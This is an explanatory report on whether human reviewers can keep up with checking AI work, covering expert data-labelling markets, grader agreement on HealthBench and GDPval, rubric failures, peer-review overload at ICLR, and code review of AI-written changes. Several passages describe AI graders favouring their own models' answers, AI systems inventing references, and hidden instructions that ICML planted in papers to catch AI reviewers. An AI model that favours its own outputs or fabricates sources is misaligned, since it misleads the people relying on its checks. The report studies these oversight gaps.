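The closest evidence comes from children. According to *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, several studies have found that poorer readers notice fewer inconsistencies in a text than their peers and are less likely to do something about it when they don't understand something. But schoolchildren vary much more in reading ability than engineers or lawyers do, so the difference among professional checkers may be small.

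In a study described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people with good comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out details they would have used. Strong readers who check only the summary may therefore lose some of the benefit of their skill. However, the study measured understanding and did not ask anyone to find errors.

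The experiments on AI outputs were not designed to test whether better readers judge more accurately. Wen and colleagues leave the effect of evaluators' ability for others to study. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those who did very badly in a trial round, often by agreeing with whatever the model argued. This would have reduced any measured difference between strong and weak readers. One participant in Bowman and colleagues' timed experiment did much better than the rest, but the reason might be better reading, more effort or a good search strategy.

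Time pressure may also hide differences in reading ability, since even an excellent reader has to skim 5,000 tokens in three minutes. If so, a decline in literacy would do little harm to hurried grading, which is already poor, and more harm to the slow, careful reviews that people rely on when a mistake would be serious.

A simple experiment could test how reading skill, subject knowledge and time affect people's ability to check long AI outputs. Researchers could give a few hundred professionals a reading test like PIAAC's and a test of subject knowledge, then ask them to check a long AI report with planted errors, giving half of them an hour and the rest a day. If the better readers found more errors only when they had a day, employers would need to hire good readers and give them enough time. If only subject knowledge predicted success, the decline in literacy would matter much less for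 specialist checking than the loss of junior jobs.

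## Do AI developers have enough expert evaluators?

AI developers can draw on tens of thousands of educated people to grade and correct their models' work, and many of those people want more hours than they can get. Developers may still struggle to find specialists in some fields, where recruiters advertise pay of hundreds of dollars an hour. But in published accounts of this hiring, no one seems to identify weak reading as the problem.

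### From 40 contractors to tens of thousands

In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 generalist contractors. Developers now buy much of this work from specialised recruiters. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which look for bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

Josh Dzieza (2026), who interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge, traces the change to industry fears that progress was stalling. Training on people's preferences had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code works and the model can learn by trial and error. Developers therefore began paying professionals in fields without such tests to write down exactly what good work looks like.

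Most headcounts come from the recruiters themselves. Mercor says about 30,000 people do paid work for it in a given week. Scale AI advertises a pool of over 700,000 graduates, though this probably includes many who have signed up but rarely work. Surge AI and Turing don't seem to have published comparable numbers.

Mercor also says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, an undated article that cites Bloomberg, puts the figure at more than $2 million. The lower figure is probably older, which would mean Mercor's spending has grown quickly.

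On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. At that rate, Mercor's $4 million a day would pay for nearly 19 hours of work a week from each of its 30,000 contractors. This is a rough estimate, because Mercor's typical rate may be higher and some contractors work far more than others.

Pay for experts varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes adverts offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields. Its data come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

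| Field | Highest median, per hour | Lowest median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority. AITraining.jobs can also earn a commission when people sign up through its links. Its figures are advertised rates, and actual hourly earnings can be lower. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a television producer, switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions to appear to work faster.

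### What evaluators do now

Ranking two answers is now a small part of an evaluator's job. Much of it involves rubrics, written lists of criteria for scoring an output. A rubric for the imaginary flood report might award points for using the same sea wall cost throughout and for considering the next town along the coast.

On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote requests for a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and a rubric defining that answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Dzieza also describes people who grade answers against rubrics, grade the rubrics, or write out the reasoning that leads to an ideal answer so that a model can imitate it.

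Developers often want only tasks that their models fail, so evaluators have to find the models' weaknesses before they can write a rubric. Some teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers spend days playing the staff of an invented company, producing a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to set problems for a model.

Writing a rubric requires different judgement from marking a finished answer, because the writer has to anticipate likely errors and omissions before seeing the answers that a model will use the rubric to score.

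### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria. The test has 5,000 conversations, so each has about ten criteria on average.

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case. The physicians judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed on about 65% of cases. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is only modestly better.

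How strict or lenient a physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing the harshest and most lenient graders would do little to reduce it. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, because two people can pass the same share of answers without passing the same ones. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit from having physicians grade within their own specialty, but they could easily have missed a benefit because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

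Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement among physicians about two and a half times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer cases might therefore improve agreement without any new physicians. The improvement would probably be modest, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

OpenAI's GDPval test involved longer pieces of work, and its experts needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion or professional recognition (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than one in ten to write tasks.

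On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do each task, at a cost of $361. Grading a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. Grading therefore took about a quarter as long as doing the task, which supports the idea that good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

But the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. OpenAI also asked other professionals to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human expert, and they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. An expert's quick verdict on a long piece of work is less useful if another expert might reverse it.

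### What it costs to grade 10,000 long outputs

If a developer wants two people to grade each of 10,000 long outputs, the 20,000 gradings would take about 36,300 hours at GDPval's average of 109 minutes per grading.

The cost depends on whom the developer hires. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the $86 from median US wages, about $47 an hour, and note that such experienced people probably cost more. The table also uses the top advertised rates for software engineers ($120) and civil rights attorneys ($400). Its second row assumes that each output is a 50,000-word report that takes 6.5 hours to read carefully, without opening any sources.

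| Type of output | Total hours | At $47 an hour | At $120 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to GDPval's | 36,300 | $1.7 million | $4.4 million | $14.5 million |
| 50,000-word reports | 130,000 | $6.2 million | $15.6 million | $52 million |

These amounts leave out recruitment, training and the recruiter's fee. If the two graders disagreed about 29% of the GDPval-style outputs and a third person settled each disagreement, the job would take another 5,300 hours and cost another $250,000 at median wages.

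A large developer could afford this. The $1.7 million is less than half of what Mercor says it pays its contractors in a day, and about 180 people working 20 hours a week could finish the grading in ten weeks. Grading the 50,000-word reports would take 650 people. That might be a problem if all the reports were about coastal engineering, but not if they covered dozens of subjects.

Human grading is much harder to sustain during training, when a model may produce millions of answers. Grading each of a million outputs twice would take 3.6 million hours and cost $172 million at median wages. It would occupy about 18,000 people for ten weeks, which is more than half of Mercor's weekly workforce. Developers therefore have good reason to look for substitutes for human graders, even when plenty of people want the work.

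### Are evaluators scarce?

The rates offered to lawyers and doctors may only reflect what they can earn elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of a shortage. An attorney who can bill a client $400 an hour has little reason to grade answers for $50, however many attorneys there are. An increase in pay for the same task would be stronger evidence of a shortage, but the clearest changes in pay for particular projects are cuts.

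Dzieza reports that about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project early and invited them to do the same job for $16. Thousands accepted. The work required little expertise, so the cut isn't evidence about the supply of doctors. But another worker, who had been writing rubrics, moved to a nearly identical project that was harder and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and deadlines tightened as projects went on.

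Many contractors also spend a lot of time waiting for work. The rubric writer had applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual. Recruiters lose little by signing up too many people, because they pay contractors only when there is work. A surplus even helps them, since contractors hurry to claim tasks before others do.

Job adverts are a poor guide to shortages. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles on 5 December 2026, including a $50-an-hour post that had been up for nine months. The company may have struggled to find anyone, or it may have kept the advert open to build a list of candidates. GDPval's rejection of nine in ten applicants is just as ambiguous, because good applicants could have been plentiful or rare.

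Demand for experts seems to be growing. PYMNTS reports that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs and that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude".

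Many kinds of work also have few tests for AI. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 208 of 923 US occupations where existing tests include at least five problems for some task. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells the expertise needed to fill such gaps, so it has an interest in pointing them out. Developers may not have tried to hire radiographers or midwives, or the work may be too physical for the tests they use, so the gaps don't show that these experts are hard to hire.

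A shortage and a surplus of experts can exist together because developers keep changing what they want. Dzieza describes a typical project in which a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and a recruiter signs up chemists. After seeing the first results, the developer may decide that it needs only organic chemists. For a few weeks, the recruiter is then short of organic chemists while the other chemists have no work.

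A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had steady rubric work for a year, until models could answer even questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The worker went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to at most one, and then spent five months without a project. The developer no longer needed as many linguists, at least for problems of that kind. This resembles the "codifier's curse" described by Catalini and colleagues, in which experts help to automate their own jobs.

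The supply of evaluators also depends on a weak job market. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In August 2025, the graduate recruitment site Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each received 26% more applications. If hiring recovered, many of these people would probably leave, and developers would have to pay more. The people available now also learned their professions before AI took over much of the routine work, so today's surplus doesn't guarantee that there will be enough evaluators in fifteen years.

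### When evaluators use AI themselves

Recruiting companies sell human expertise, so they forbid their contractors to use AI. But their staff told Dzieza that they constantly have to screen out AI-written work.

One retail expert had to write requests that a model could not handle. When the target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, the expert turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they would fail at. The expert then used another chatbot to make the text sound more human.

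This is one case, and it involved setting a task rather than grading an answer. Nobody seems to have published data on how often evaluators use a chatbot to do the grading. If many do, developers are paying specialist rates for a chatbot's grades, and the chatbot's blind spots will end up in the data meant to correct them.

The case is also weak evidence that recruiters can't find capable people. The expert seems to have used AI because the time allowed had been cut by more than half. Working conditions may also explain some other poor work. Lawyers, scientists and writers complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. One manager answered a request for guidance with a picture of a corgi and the advice to use their judgement.

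### Substitutes for human labels

Developers can reduce the number of outputs people have to grade in three main ways: feedback from another model, automatic tests, and rubrics that a model applies. Each still depends on human judgement at some point.

With AI feedback, a model compares or scores outputs in place of a person. Such a grader can match experts well. Borgohain and Mariathas note that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as often as the physicians agreed with one another. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other.

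OpenAI could get those results only by first paying physicians and other professionals to grade the same work. People also write the grader's instructions and decide how much disagreement is acceptable. A grader that did well on last year's models may also do less well on stronger ones. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with people when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommended human experts as the main way to grade GDPval.

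Automatic tests replace human grading more completely than other methods do. In programming, a computer can run the model's code and reward the model if the code passes. But a person still has to choose the problem and decide what counts as passing, or at least approve a test that a model wrote. Code can also pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want.

The success of automatic tests in programming seems to have increased the demand for experts in other fields, because developers wanted something similar for law and medicine. Rubrics come close, since a model can use a rubric written by a physician to score any number of answers. If a developer generated 100 answers to each of HealthBench's 5,000 questions, a model could score all 500,000 without a physician reading any of them.

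Rubrics cover only what their writers anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to medical questions and used another model to insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose. Models then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. On HealthBench and two similar tests, the most common result was a tie. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score.

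Even on HealthBench, where the rubrics did best, they scored the original answer higher in only about 60% of pairs, counting each tie as half. Chance would give 50%. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors in pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or a patient's treatment. The experiment may still be harsher than everyday use, because the errors were planted and the original answers may also have contained mistakes.

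A stronger model would not solve the problem by itself. Farrow and colleagues tried two other graders on HealthBench, and ties remained the most common result. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact that the error had changed. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although the clinical reviewers generally considered them serious. A rubric's author can require an answer to recommend the right drug but can't easily list every wrong dose a model might give.

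Developers can also use models to write the rubrics. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that expert-written rubrics tend to be better and closer to what people prefer, but are harder to produce in large numbers. They also cite a study in which training a model to score well on rubrics made its answers more complete but less factually accurate. Rubrics therefore reduce the number of evaluators a developer needs, but they make each rubric author's oversights more harmful, since one missing criterion affects every answer the model scores.

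### Does anyone test evaluators' reading?

Patwardhan and colleagues don't list reading ability among the entry requirements for GDPval, though the quiz may have tested it indirectly, since applicants first had to understand the training material. Mercor screens many applicants through video interviews with an AI. Recruiters advertise evaluators' degrees, former employers and professional achievements, and developers ask for people from particular fields.

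A degree doesn't guarantee strong reading, as graduates' PIAAC scores show. Professional experience is probably better evidence, because a lawyer who couldn't follow a contract would struggle to stay in practice for fourteen years. Choosing evaluators by the quality of their past work could also remove poor readers without anyone testing their reading. For example, OpenAI promoted people to review GDPval tasks if they had consistently produced good ones.

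None of this shows that evaluators read well enough. A developer that doesn't measure its evaluators' reading wouldn't know whether they miss errors because they read poorly. But if employers had trouble finding good readers, some would probably test applicants' reading or complain about the shortage, and their complaints seem to be about other things.

There doesn't seem to be a general shortage of readers either. Mercor's 30,000 weekly contractors equal about one in 2,700 of the roughly 80 million strong readers in the countries PIAAC covered, and even Scale AI's 700,000 would be less than 1%. Reading ability could start to limit hiring if Mercor grew by three orders of magnitude, as Foody hopes. It would then have 30 million contractors, equal to more than a third of those strong readers, and requiring knowledge of a subject such as organic chemistry would shrink the pool further.

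## Is human review of AI-written reports and code keeping up?

The largest machine-learning conferences still find people to review tens of thousands of papers, but each paper now gets fewer reviews, and the reviews repeat one another more. In software, AI helps programmers propose more changes, and experienced developers have to read them. Most documented failures of review seem to come from a shortage of time, people or motivation. Reviewers' weak reading skills may also contribute, but almost nobody has measured this.

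### More papers than reviewers can handle

Peer review is the best-measured case of specialists judging long, difficult documents. Three or four reviewers assess each paper submitted to a conference, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. The papers are much shorter than a 50,000-word report, and people wrote some of them without AI. But the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, publishes its reviews, so researchers can study them.

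*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares ICLR's 2024 and 2025 conferences. Submissions rose by 59.8% but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%, so the average chair's load went from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. The number of reviewers more than doubled because ICLR had begun to require authors to help with reviewing, but that rule did not cover area chairs.

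A year later, the shortage had moved. The table uses figures from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
| Submissions per area chair | 14.1 | 11.9 | −15% |
| Submissions per 100 reviewers | 63 | 90 | +42% |

ICLR solved its problem with area chairs by recruiting twice as many, but reviewers became harder to find. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), submissions for 2027 were likely to exceed 60,000.

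*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) collected ICLR's 2027 reviews eight days after their publication and found 40,559 papers with at least three reviews. This was about twice as many papers as in a similar collection a year earlier, but the number of reviews rose by only two-thirds, from 75,674 to 125,850, so the average fell from 3.9 reviews per paper to 3.1.

According to *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), ICLR now requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Three submissions need at least nine reviews, so the rule produces enough reviews for them only if co-authors review papers too.

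Reviewing also takes a lot of time. If a proper review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, reviewers for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, spent about 184,000 hours on its 30,709 submissions in 2026, or 92 years of full-time work. About three-quarters of those hours went to rejected papers. People looking for errors in difficult prose can read about 16,000 to 18,000 words in two hours. That is enough time to read most papers, but it leaves little to check the references or run the code.

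Submission growth has varied across other fields. The shared review system for computational linguistics received 17,000 submissions in one 2026 cycle, up from 8,000 in the equivalent 2025 cycle (Reiter 2026, *what is the purpose of acl conferences*). In economics, AI writing had reached 25% to 50% of working papers by the summer of 2026, but Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*) found less dramatic growth in submissions to conferences and journals.

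It is hard to tell how much of the growth AI caused. Machine learning was expanding rapidly before AI could write a paper, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cautions that ICLR's totals can't show that automation caused the increase. Evidence from the management journal *Organization Science* is more direct. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), the journal's submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and much of the increase came from manuscripts that appeared heavily AI-assisted.

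### Do the extra reviews find more problems?

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that the number of reviews written for ICLR rose 16-fold between 2019 and 2026. Their average length fell from a peak of 507 words in 2022 to 425 in 2024, then rose to 439 in 2026. Reviewers also became less confident in their judgements. Shorter reviews and lower confidence don't prove that reviews got worse, since a short review can identify a fatal flaw, and less confidence may be appropriate when people review papers outside their specialty.

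Gusev measured whether different reviewers find different problems, which is closer to measuring usefulness. An AI model listed the criticisms in each review and matched those that described the same problem. Gusev then divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. For example, if one review raises five problems, another raises eight and they share two, their overlap is 40%.

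Average overlap between reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviewers raised as many criticisms as before, but a third review added an average of 5.46 new problems to those in the other two, down from 6.12. This weakens the main reason for having several checkers, which is that each can find errors the others miss.

ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which may have led more reviewers to name the same central problems. AI models matched the criticisms, and Gusev did not have a person check the matches. But overlap rose whichever of four models did the matching, and criticisms from unrelated papers almost never matched, so the rise is probably real.

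Reviewing was already unreliable. NeurIPS had two independent committees judge a sample of papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, giving each paper eight reviews raised the chance of acceptance from 74% to 90% for papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. But the conference would need nearly three times as many expert hours.

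Area chairs could catch some of what reviewers miss, but they don't all try. In interviews for *Hands-Off or Hands-On* (2026), some chairs engaged closely with the papers, while others acted more like judges and deferred to the reviewers' consensus. If an area chair only reads the reviews, a mistake that every reviewer missed will stay in the paper.

### AI-written reviews

Some reviewers hand part of the job to AI. The problem became public in November 2025 after Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of a paper he had submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. He asked for help on social media, and Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, offered to analyse the whole conference (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). Pangram estimated that 21% of the conference's reviews were AI-generated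 (Emi, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, 2025).

Other estimates vary widely. Gusev ran two AI-text detectors on the reviews for ICLR 2027; MELD flagged 62.7% of them and GigaCheck flagged 16.8%. MELD also flagged about 40% of reviews that people had written and AI had only polished, so its figure includes many reviews by people who may have done the reading themselves. GigaCheck flagged only 8% of the polished reviews, but it missed about a third of a set written entirely by AI. The share of reviews in which AI did most of the judging therefore remains very uncertain.

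AI use seems to explain some of the increase in overlap. When MELD flagged two reviews of the same paper, they shared more problems than two unflagged reviews did. Gusev calculated that if overlap between all reviews had risen only as much as it did between unflagged ones, the increase would have been 3.7 percentage points instead of 9.3. This doesn't show that AI caused the rest, because people who use AI may also be the ones who put less effort into a review.

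Gusev also cites a study which found that AI reviewers draw more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses drawn from appendices rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in a year. Busy people tend to skip appendices, so AI may be finding real faults that they would have missed, but it may also be filling reviews with minor complaints.

Allowing AI in peer review may have little effect on decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a third large machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that banned AI or one that allowed limited use. Allowing AI made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and barely changed scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, which makes any effect of AI use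 harder to detect. The experiment also didn't measure the accuracy of reviews, so both groups might have missed the same errors.

Conferences have treated this as an incentive problem. Most reviewers are also authors who have to review other people's papers to get their own considered, and a careful review earns them little. For ICML 2026, organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI use particular phrases in its review. According to Mao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, they rejected papers by reviewers they caught breaking the rules. ICLR now makes reviewers record their first impressions without AI, and may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if the record is AI-written or differs substantially from the final review.

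Such penalties may stop reviewers from copying a chatbot's verdict, but they don't give anyone more time to read. They also raise the stakes for reviewers who already have a reason to be unfair. Li and colleagues point out that reviewers compete with the authors they judge and can help keep a rival out by giving a low score. Their evidence for how often this would happen comes from simulations, so we can infer little from it about real reviewers.

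### Invented references

A reviewer can spot an invented reference with little skill, given the time and inclination to look it up. ICLR (2026) reported in a retrospective that many submissions to its 2026 conference cited documents that did not exist or gave badly wrong details. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a report by the detection company GPTZero of more than 50 "hallucinations" in ICLR submissions. We can't calculate a rate from that figure without knowing how many papers GPTZero checked.

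ICLR relied on software rather than ordinary reviewers to find these references. The software compared each paper's references with databases and the web, and it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs who run the conference then checked them again, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let authors appeal.

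Reviewers would struggle to check every reference themselves. If a paper has 40 references and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all adds more than three hours to a review. ICLR's 2026 reviewers wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each, so at that rate checking references would have taken each reviewer about 14 hours.

Authors are best placed to catch an invented reference, because they should have read the source before citing it. But some don't seem to understand even their own papers. In September 2026, an editor at TMLR, a machine-learning journal, invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. These papers had already looked bad, so they are not typical. But when authors skip their own check, the reviewer may be the first person to read the work closely.

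### Limiting submissions

If reviewers are scarce, organisers can reduce the number of papers. ICLR's 2027 rules limit each person to 20 submissions. Authors who have never published at a major conference can submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR explains that a rapidly growing field has more newcomers than people experienced enough to judge their work. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers and chairs. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the list.

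So ICLR attributes the problem to a shortage of people with the right expertise, not of people who can read. Its limits on submissions probably won't help much. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule for new authors blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of reviewing hours but also blocked about 6% of the best papers.

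Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose having twenty people rank a short summary of each paper and giving full reviews to only about 30% of submissions. Even without an AI model to screen out weak papers first, this would take 3.8 expert hours per submission, down from six. The proposal relies on people judging papers about as well from summaries as from a full reading. Nobody has tested that for these conferences, and a well-written summary could hide an error in the paper's methods.

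Other publishers have also introduced limits. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited people to two submissions a month from October 2026. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). In November, the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) explained its own limit by saying that AI has made many of the tasks involved in writing a paper easier.

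### A government report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The 237-page report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

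Deloitte's staff should have caught the errors before delivering the report, and the department's officials should have caught them before accepting it, but the report was published with the errors in it. They came to light because Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, read the report and noticed a book supposedly by a colleague on a subject outside her field.

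Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to return the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version in October listed 127 sources instead of 141 and disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge's subject knowledge made the invented book easy to spot, but a junior official could also have caught it by searching a library catalogue. The size of the fee gives no reason to think Deloitte couldn't afford to check 141 references. More likely, nobody had a strong enough reason to open them, perhaps because Deloitte's staff trusted the draft and the department trusted Deloitte. Someone may also have been told to check the references and rushed. Public accounts of the case don't settle which explanation is right.

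If the recommendations did not change when 14 sources were removed, as the department said in its defence, those sources may have had little to do with the conclusions. A checker could confirm that all the references exist and still not know whether the advice follows from them, which is harder to judge.

### How much more code is there to review?

Software developers usually review one another's work before it becomes part of a program. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request. Automatic tests run on it, and a colleague reads it and decides whether to merge it.

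Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated in *Science* in January 2026 that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. The share is surely higher now. Claude and GPT-6 wrote all the code and text for *Twice-Told Critiques*, which Gusev supervised and edited.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Heavy AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and a 154% increase in average request size. If both figures apply to the same teams, those teams had about five times as much code to review. Review times were 91% longer, though this probably includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. The company has an interest in showing that managers need better data, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

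Independent research also suggests that the extra work falls on experienced people. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. After the AI assistant Copilot became available, the core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. Copilot helped less experienced contributors write more, but someone who knew the project still had to check their work. Review in these projects is limited by the number of such people and the hours they have, because a newcomer who reads well can't replace someone who knows why the program works as it does.

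There seems to be little solid data on how many changes developers merge without reading them. The closest evidence is a study by Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) of 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers, who look after a project, merged 84% of them, compared with 91% of similar requests made without Claude Code. They made no changes to about 55% of the Claude Code requests they merged. An unchanged merge could follow a careful review or none at all, so the results show that maintainers often trust this code, but not whether that trust is justified.

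Hao He and colleagues (2025) studied 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from automatic code analysis rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. A warning isn't necessarily a defect, and more complex code may do more. Still, complex code takes longer to review, so an increase now could slow reviewers for years.

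### What tests catch and what they miss

A computer can find some errors in code before anyone reads it. For example, a test can check that a function for converting feet to metres turns ten feet into 3.048 metres. Automatic analysis can also find common security flaws and unused variables. No comparable test could establish whether a report on flood defences gives sound advice.

But a test only checks whether the program does what somebody asked for. Suppose a town commissions software that sends a flood warning when the river rises above three metres, although the streets begin to flood at two. The code can pass every test because the mistake is in the specification. Or if nobody thought to ask what should happen when the river gauge breaks, the program may treat a missing reading as a low river and send no warning. To find either problem, a checker has to know something about rivers and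 ask what the software is for, much as the official has to think of the neighbouring town that the flood report leaves out.

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use, even when the specification is right. In March 2026, the research group METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for their own open-source projects. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Their objections included badly written code and damage to other parts of the program. AI agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote the fixes, so newer agents may do better.

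Automatic checks can also fail without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan point out that a program can build successfully even when the tool that should scan it for flaws has failed to analyse it. A developer who relies on the absence of warnings would then treat unchecked code as safe.

### How developers oversee coding agents

An agent can edit many files, run tests and revise its work before it asks a person for approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite interview research which found that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so they read the plan and pay less attention to the code. They also become less familiar with the code they review, which makes even simple problems harder to find and fix.

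Agents ask for permission so often that users can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This has little to do with reading skill, since a developer who could understand any of the requests may still approve the fiftieth without reading it carefully. A manager could reduce the risk by having the agent ask less often about harmless actions.

Developers can review AI code closely when they care about the result, but it takes time. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer when using AI, partly because they spent time checking and correcting its code. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but the trial shows that people who know a project well don't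 automatically approve AI code.

### An open-source project under pressure

Reviewers have even less control over their workload when anyone can send them something to check. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports had described real vulnerabilities.

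The curl project received about two reports a week. Three or four members of its seven-person security team would each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report, for a total of 3 to 24 hours of work a week. Stenberg works on curl full time, but said that some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, which a single convincing but false report could use up.

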